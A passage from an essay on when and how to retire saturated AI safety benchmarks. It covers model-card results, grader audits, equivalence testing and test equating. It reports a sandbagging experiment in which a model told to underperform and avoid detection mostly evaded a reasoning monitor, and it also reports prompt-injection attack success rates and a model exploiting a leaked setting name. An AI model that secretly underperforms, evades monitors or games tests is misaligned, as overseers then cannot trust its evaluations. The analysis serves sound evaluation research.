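The protein-binding test had a different fault. It presented five candidate proteins without saying that only one would bind to the target, but some early versions of a model worked this out from a setting whose name included "single_true". Astra's final score was 0%, so the leak did not produce a high score in that run. It could have produced one for another model, and no statistic based on the final scores would have revealed the leak.

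OpenAI published results from both tests one last time. Reporting an old test alongside its replacement for one release helps readers tell whether a change in results comes from the model or the test.

### A health test with little room left

HealthBench is a public test of the quality and safety of models' answers to health questions. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models, meaning differences in their scores may no longer reflect real differences in quality. OpenAI recommends measuring further progress with HealthBench Professional, which is designed for use by clinicians.

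| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

The top HealthBench score is only 58.3 out of 100, so a rule that retired tests only when scores approached 100 would keep HealthBench. OpenAI's better reason for preferring the Professional version is that gains on it have been much more predictive of gains on other tests that OpenAI keeps separate. A developer can check a safety test the same way, by asking whether its scores still predict failures found by other means, such as expert attacks or reviews of real conversations.

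The HealthBench scores also depend on a correction for length. Longer answers have more chances to meet the grader's criteria, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Before the correction, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6. After it, Sol led 57.0 to 56.5. The correction moved the two models by 3.3 points relative to each other, more than the 2.5 points separating all five models, so a reasonable change to the scoring can decide which model comes first.

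### Replacements can saturate too

OpenAI retired two prompt-injection tests with Astra because recent models had saturated them. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI had already warned about its tests of email connectors and function calls, which shared some data with the model's training. The model could therefore score well because it had seen similar attacks in training, so high scores did not show how well it would resist new ones.

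The replacement test used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. By the next generation, this test too had little room left to show improvement, as resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. On a companion test, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, Astra reached 99.99%, which OpenAI called saturated.

Results from the security company Gray Swan were further from the ceiling. The company used 1,810 attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

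Some of the wider spread comes from allowing repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, failure rates of 0.21% and 3.77% per attempt would become about 3% and 44% over 15 attempts. Calculating this from an old test's scores gives a developer no new evidence. Gray Swan's results are more useful because they come from different attacks, written by a different group.

Hacking tests saturated in a similar way. OpenAI used Capture the Flag and CVE-Bench to decide whether models reached its "High" level of cyber capability. It replaced both with other tests, including ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

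OpenAI thinks exposure to old flaws in training may have inflated that result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore made a second version containing only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On these, Astra took full control of the program much more often than Sol did, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. New items in the same format were enough to restore a difference between the models.

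That difference did not make the model less dangerous. OpenAI had also tested Astra against well-protected browsers and operating systems, and concluded that the model had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability. It strengthened its safeguards in response.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A test used to check a danger threshold only has to show which side of the threshold a model is on, so it can still be useful when two models tie. On one of OpenAI's protein-design tests, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, both below the threshold of 0.600. The tie doesn't matter if the threshold is sensible and the models performed as well as they could on the test.

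A test can also stop being useful for ruling out danger well before models reach full marks. On TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI said the test may be approaching saturation. More than a third of the marks were still available, but Astra was already far above the 36.4% threshold, which came from the scores of 12 experts. The remaining marks can help to compare models, but they won't help a developer argue that its models lack the ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

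OpenAI has four tests for the "High" level in biology. Astra scored below the threshold on only one, a set of 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the other three.

The thresholds are partly a matter of judgement. For the three newest tests of the "Critical" level in biology, OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts and described the thresholds as preliminary. For the most sensitive tests, OpenAI also used a version of the model without the usual refusal training, so that refusals would not lower the scores.

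A model that deliberately did badly would be harder to deal with. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly chose to underperform. This makes a low score weaker evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that Astra underperformed deliberately in its real capability tests.

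The GPT-6.2 card has separate sections for the tests used to assess each level and for "additional informational assessments". A developer can do the same to keep publishing an old test's results for continuity without letting them influence a safety decision.

When Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out a capability in Claude Opus 4.6, the company relied on its staff's opinions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February 2026 decision on automated research was based mainly on the survey of 16 staff mentioned earlier.

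A survey can draw on experience that a short test misses, but 16 people are a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had agreed, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. Employees who use the same tools and discuss the same model also don't form fully independent opinions. A survey could be more convincing if the company published the exact question, how it chose the respondents and what tasks they had tried, and if outsiders could repeat some of those tasks.

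Google DeepMind's safety framework sets "alert thresholds" below the level of capability that the company considers dangerous, so that crossing one triggers a closer assessment before a model reaches that level. Once every new model crosses the alert threshold, the alert no longer distinguishes between them, and the company has to rely on the closer assessment or a harder test. It can't treat repeated alerts as false alarms just because earlier models turned out to be below the dangerous level.

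### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Bunched scores can also affect how much testing a company has to do. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter reduces some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company may not need independent outside evaluators for the risk in question.

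The new model has to meet three conditions for that risk:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant short benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. Here a higher score means a more dangerous capability.
- The company knows of no difference in the models' design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

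A saturated benchmark makes the second condition too easy to meet. If the reference model already scores 100%, no new model can score higher, however much more capable it is. A grader that rejects some correct answers can cause the same problem below 100%, because two models of very different ability could both score 90%.

A small benchmark can hide a large change if a company treats "not significantly different" as "equal". If the reference model scores 60% on 60 questions and the new model answers a separate set of 60, the new model would have to score about 77% for the usual significance test to show a difference. A company could therefore describe a 15-point rise as within the margin of error, even though a rise that large is not negligible.

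The Code has several protections against this. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, which should exclude any that leading models have already saturated. The company must also leave a safety margin when it lacks information about the reference model. That model must either have completed the Code's full risk process with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code was published. In either case, the company can't use it if there are good reasons to think its risks are unacceptable. If the model later stops qualifying, the company has to find another or give up the reduced requirements.

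The third condition is probably the strongest protection when a benchmark has saturated. If experts find that the new model can complete attacks the old one couldn't, equal benchmark scores don't cancel that evidence. But this protection works only if someone looks for such differences, and one benefit of qualifying is less outside testing.

The Code doesn't specify how many points count as negligible. If a regulator set the limit at two points, a company whose models both scored about 60% would need about 7,400 questions per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase. Giving both models the same questions could reduce that number considerably, but a benchmark with a few dozen questions would still be much too small.

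## A retirement rule worked through on one test

OpenAI explains its retirement decisions in words, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't define a negligible margin. San Joaquin and colleagues, whose framework comes closest to a published retirement rule, deliberately set no thresholds either. They compare their criteria to case law, which develops through precedent and experience. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators decide at the design stage how they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark, but don't provide a procedure.

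The procedure below combines the methods already described. It is not an existing standard, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

### The procedure

1. Before seeing any new scores, write down which models to compare and the smallest difference in true unsafe rates that would matter. Record the exact prompts, grader and policy.
2. Measure how closely the top scores are bunched. A high saturation index is a reason to continue with the next steps, but not a reason to retire anything.
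3. Run an equivalence test, using the difference from step 1 as the margin.
4. Audit the grader on planted violations and on replies known to be safe. If it makes errors, multiply the margin by its J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) and repeat the equivalence test.
5. If the models still appear equivalent and the grader is sound, try a small set of harder prompts to find out whether the old ones were too easy.
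6. Choose an action from the table.

| Gap between the models | Grader | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Within the margin, but wider on harder prompts | Sound | Retire the old prompts from comparisons and use harder ones |
| Within the margin, on harder prompts too | Sound | Stop ranking the models and keep the test as a regression check |
| Apparently within the margin | Faulty | Replace the grader, regrade the stored replies and test again |
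| Too little data to decide | Sound | Enlarge the test |
| Too little data to decide | Faulty | Replace the grader, then enlarge the test |
| Clearly larger than the margin | Sound | Keep using the test to compare models |
| Clearly larger than the margin | Faulty | Regrade the replies before publishing a ranking |

Two problems override the table. If the prompts have leaked into training data or no longer match the safety policy, the developer should retire them for every purpose. If the models recognise the test, the developer needs more realistic prompts.

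The equivalence test comes before the audit because it uses scores the developer already has, while the audit takes human work. The audit is still necessary after a convincing equivalence result, because a poor grader can make different models look equivalent.

The audit should include replies that are only partly harmful. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a way for AI agents to build coding benchmarks, reports a similar check on partial fixes. Its grader accepted the real fix on all 142 tasks tested and never accepted an empty change, padding or a fix for some other task, but it accepted 8% to 28% of fixes that included only the first half of the changed files. For a refusal test, the equivalent is a reply that gives half the steps of a dangerous procedure, and the developer has to decide beforehand how the grader should label it.

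### A 400-prompt example

In this invented example, a refusal test has 400 prompts, and the developer has decided that a two-point difference in unsafe rates matters. Among the top five models, Model 1 scores highest at 99% and Model 5 scores lowest at 98%. The grader has flagged four of Model 1's replies as unsafe and eight of Model 5's.

The saturation index is about 0.93, or "very high", with Akhtar and colleagues' default setting, but about 0.26, or "low", with the textbook standard error, so the label depends on the setting, as it does for MATH-500.

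The one-point gap has a standard error of 0.86 points, so its 90% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. The top of the interval is above two points, so the developer can't call the models equivalent. The interval also includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant, and there is too little data to decide either way.

This calculation treats the two models' results as independent. Suppose instead that both models answered the same prompts and that Model 5 failed all four prompts that Model 1 failed. The interval would then be roughly 0.2 to 1.8 points, though the approximation is poor with so few disagreements. The developer might conclude that the models were equivalent and retire the test without auditing the grader.

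That would be a mistake because the grader caught only 50 of 100 planted violations in the audit, though it raised no false alarms on 100 safe replies. Its estimated J is therefore 0.5, so a two-point margin in true unsafe rates shrinks to one point in the grader's labels. Neither interval fits within the smaller margin.

Correcting the scores for the missed violations doubles both unsafe rates:

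| | Model 1 | Model 5 | Gap | 90% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's labels | 1% | 2% | 1 point | −0.4 to 2.4 points |
| Corrected | 2% | 4% | 2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 points |

The correction doubles the uncertainty along with the gap, so it adds no statistical power. The corrected interval is also slightly too narrow, because it treats the grader's sensitivity as exactly 50%. With 100 planted violations, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. It could be even lower on real replies if planted violations are easier to catch than real ones.

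The false-alarm rate is an even bigger uncertainty. A grader that wrongly flags 3% of safe replies would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 100 of them. It would wrongly flag about 12 of 400 safe replies. That is more than this grader flagged for either model, so every violation it reported could be a false alarm.

The grader flagged only 12 replies across the two models, so a person could read them all in an afternoon and see how many of the flags are real, though not how many violations the grader missed. Testing the grader on more safe replies would take longer. Even to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, the developer would need about 600 safe replies without a false alarm.

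People could read the other 788 replies to find the missed violations. The developer would then have correct labels but still too few prompts. If the true unsafe rates are 2% and 4%, a test with 400 prompts and perfect labels has only about a 38% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,140 prompts per model with a perfect grader and about 2,300 with this one.

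The developer should therefore replace the grader first and then enlarge the test. A sensible target is about 1,250 prompts, enough to detect the estimated difference and to give about an 80% chance of showing equivalence if both models have a true unsafe rate of 3%. If the true gap is about one point, the result may still be inconclusive. Until the new results are in, the developer has no grounds for ranking the two models or calling them equally safe.

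### Running the old and new tests together

After these changes, the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones. A model that scored 98% last year might score 95% on the new version without having become less safe. The developer needs to run the same models on both versions during an overlap period.

The developer should change the grader and the prompts one at a time. First, the developer uses the new grader to regrade the stored replies to the old prompts, so any change in the scores comes from the grader. Then the models answer the new prompts, and the new grader labels those replies too.

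This only works if the developer has kept the replies. *Benchmark Factory* did not store the code its agents wrote, so rescoring required running the agents again on new tasks. It also found that changing the grader shifted the models' scores but not their ranking. It therefore freezes the grader with each benchmark and recalibrates the pass thresholds if the grader changes.

Exam boards have dealt with the same problem for about a century. As Kolen (1988) explains, a student who takes an easier version of an exam has an unfair advantage unless the testing program adjusts the scores. This adjustment is known as equating. The simplest method gives both versions to the same people and matches the averages and spreads of the scores:

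equivalent new score = new average + (new spread / old spread) × (old score − old average)

People who take two versions of a test get tired and learn from the first, which can distort their results on the second. Models can start each prompt afresh, so giving them both versions works well. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models this way to link parts of a benchmark, treating them like students who sit several exams.

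Equating has strict requirements, however. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six:

- Both versions measure the same thing.
- The conditions are the same, including the scoring.
- Both versions are highly and equally reliable.
- It makes no difference to test takers which version they get.
- The conversion is the same for every group of test takers.
- The conversion works equally well in both directions.

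A harder safety test with a new grader will usually fail several of these. Reliability is a particular problem because most of the variation between top models on a saturated test may be due to chance.

Suppose five models score between 98% and 99% on the old test and between 70% and 90% on the new one, with the same relative spacing. The formula then converts each point on the old test into 20 points on the new one. A score of 98% on 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.7 points, which becomes 14 points after conversion. The developer should therefore include older and weaker models in the overlap, so that the old scores vary enough to be useful.

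Even then, a handful of models isn't enough to determine precisely how scores on one test convert to scores on the other. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined seven systems with results on two versions of METR's time-horizon test, which estimates the length of tasks that models can complete. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (95% interval about 2.0 to 2.6), so adding or multiplying by a constant would not have converted the scores correctly. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take 23 to 31 shared systems in the two cases studied, if they were as spread out as the existing ones.

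It is therefore wise to plan an overlap that is still useful if the link fails. *Measuring Change in a Changing World* (Ho, 2022) describes three levels for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of what students know. The table adapts them to safety tests.

| Level | What the developer runs | What remains if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The new test, with a few old prompts included | A rough comparison on the old prompts |
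| Silver | Both full tests on the new generation of models | The old trend up to the new generation, and a starting point for the new trend |
| Gold | Both full tests on two generations of models | Two separate measures of the change between generations |

Bronze is too weak for the 400-prompt example because a few old prompts would produce almost no failures. Silver is a reasonable minimum. Gold is worth the extra effort when the score affects release decisions. The developer may not have to wait for another release if the previous generation is still available to test.

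If the two versions measure different things, the developer should start a new trend and make the break obvious. NAEP did this in 2005 after substantial changes to its mathematics test for 17- and 18-year-olds. According to the National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017), officials ended the old trend and lowered the maximum score from 500 to 300. A safety test could likewise get a new name, so that nobody treats both sets of scores as one trend.

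### When a saturated test should stay

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that tests with high pass rates "graduate" to a regression suite, which developers run continuously to catch any decline. A test at 100% is still useful there, even though it can no longer show improvement.

A saturated safety test is worth keeping if a failure would still matter, the prompts still match the policy and the grader can recognise a serious decline. Even the poor grader in the example meets the last condition to some extent. If the true unsafe rate rose from 2% to 6% with a new model, the grader would flag 3% of replies instead of 1%, an increase from about four replies to 12.

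The developer could investigate whenever the grader flags nine or more. If the labelled rate is still 1%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of releases. If the rate has tripled, it would happen in about 85%. The developer should estimate the normal rate from several earlier runs, because four failures in a single run are a weak basis for a threshold.

When an alarm goes off, somebody should read the failures before anyone blames the model. Anthropic doesn't take scores at face value until someone has looked into the test and read some transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed several faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

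The guide also advises testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. A regression check for refusals therefore needs harmless prompts as well, or a model that refuses everything will pass.

If the developer keeps publishing 99% on a regression check alongside newer results, readers may mistake that for progress. It is better to report only whether the model passed, and give details if it didn't.

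### Retiring too early or too late

A developer who retires a test too early may lose the ability to tell whether its models are becoming safer. NAEP shows how confusing a damaged trend can be. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) investigated results that suggested a substantial decline in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Education Week (1988) reported that the US Education Department planned to fund studies to validate how the test was run, because it didn't want another such anomaly. Someone quoted in the article complained that an assessment isn't much use if people respond to surprising results by looking for other explanations. A safety team that had just changed its test would also have reason to look for other explanations if the next model scored badly.

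Early retirement also gives a developer a way to drop an inconvenient test. In the example, Model 5's true unsafe rate might be twice its rival's. If Model 5 were the developer's own, the developer could call the test saturated and remove the comparison before a better grader could confirm the difference.

San Joaquin and colleagues worry more about the opposite incentive, to keep old benchmarks that make a company's models look good. Changing a benchmark interrupts leaderboards and can undermine earlier claims. They warn that outdated tests can contribute to "safety-washing", in which companies present misleading results as progress on safety. In the example, a company could advertise a 99% safety score from a grader that misses half of the planted violations.

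Keeping a poor refusal test in a release decision is probably more dangerous than retiring a test too early, because people may rely on a model that is less safe than it looks. Early retirement is also easier to reverse if the developer keeps the prompts, the replies and a working copy of the grader. The developer can stop using the test to rank models as soon as the scores no longer support a ranking, but keep the minimum standard until a replacement is running.

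Once models have outgrown a dangerous-capability test, the developer should immediately stop citing its results as evidence of safety, even if no replacement is ready.

### Fixing the rule in advance

In the 400-prompt example, a developer could justify retiring the test just by widening the margin, because the interval from −0.4 to 2.4 points fits within a margin of three points but not two. So the developer has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, and should explain the choice in terms of harm.

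Zhang and Yang stored digital fingerprints of their settings, prompts and analysis code before collecting the judges' outputs at each stage of their study. This let them prove that they had fixed their plans in advance, because any later change would be detectable. They also logged 17 amendments and the reasons for them. A developer could do the same and give the fingerprints to an outside body without revealing the prompts.

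A fixed rule should still allow amendments, because thresholds can become outdated quickly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions on which the models available in August 2026 scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. By mid-October, 22 of the 108 models on its leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%. The test still separated models well, so a rule based on the gap between models would have kept it. A rule based on the original range would already have needed revision.

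The people who apply the rule shouldn't be the ones whose model is being tested. Anthropic found it worked best for dedicated teams to maintain the testing infrastructure while subject experts and product teams wrote most of the tasks. A similar dedicated team could run the retirement procedure for tests that a company uses only internally.

When a test supports a public safety claim or a release decision, someone outside the company should approve its retirement. San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations retire benchmarks, for example when the creators have abandoned them. They suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired benchmarks for safety-critical capabilities. Each entry would give the reason, the timetable, any replacement and advice on interpreting old results. Developers could appeal to a named contact,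 with a deadline for a decision and a review board of independent experts.

Outside approval has drawbacks, because reviewers need access to private prompts and replies, and a slow appeal could keep a misleading score in use. The company should therefore be free to stop relying on a faulty test at once, but it should need outside approval before it stops running the test or publishing the results. In the 400-prompt example, the reviewers would see that the grader had missed half of the planted violations, and they could block the test's retirement until the company had regraded the replies.
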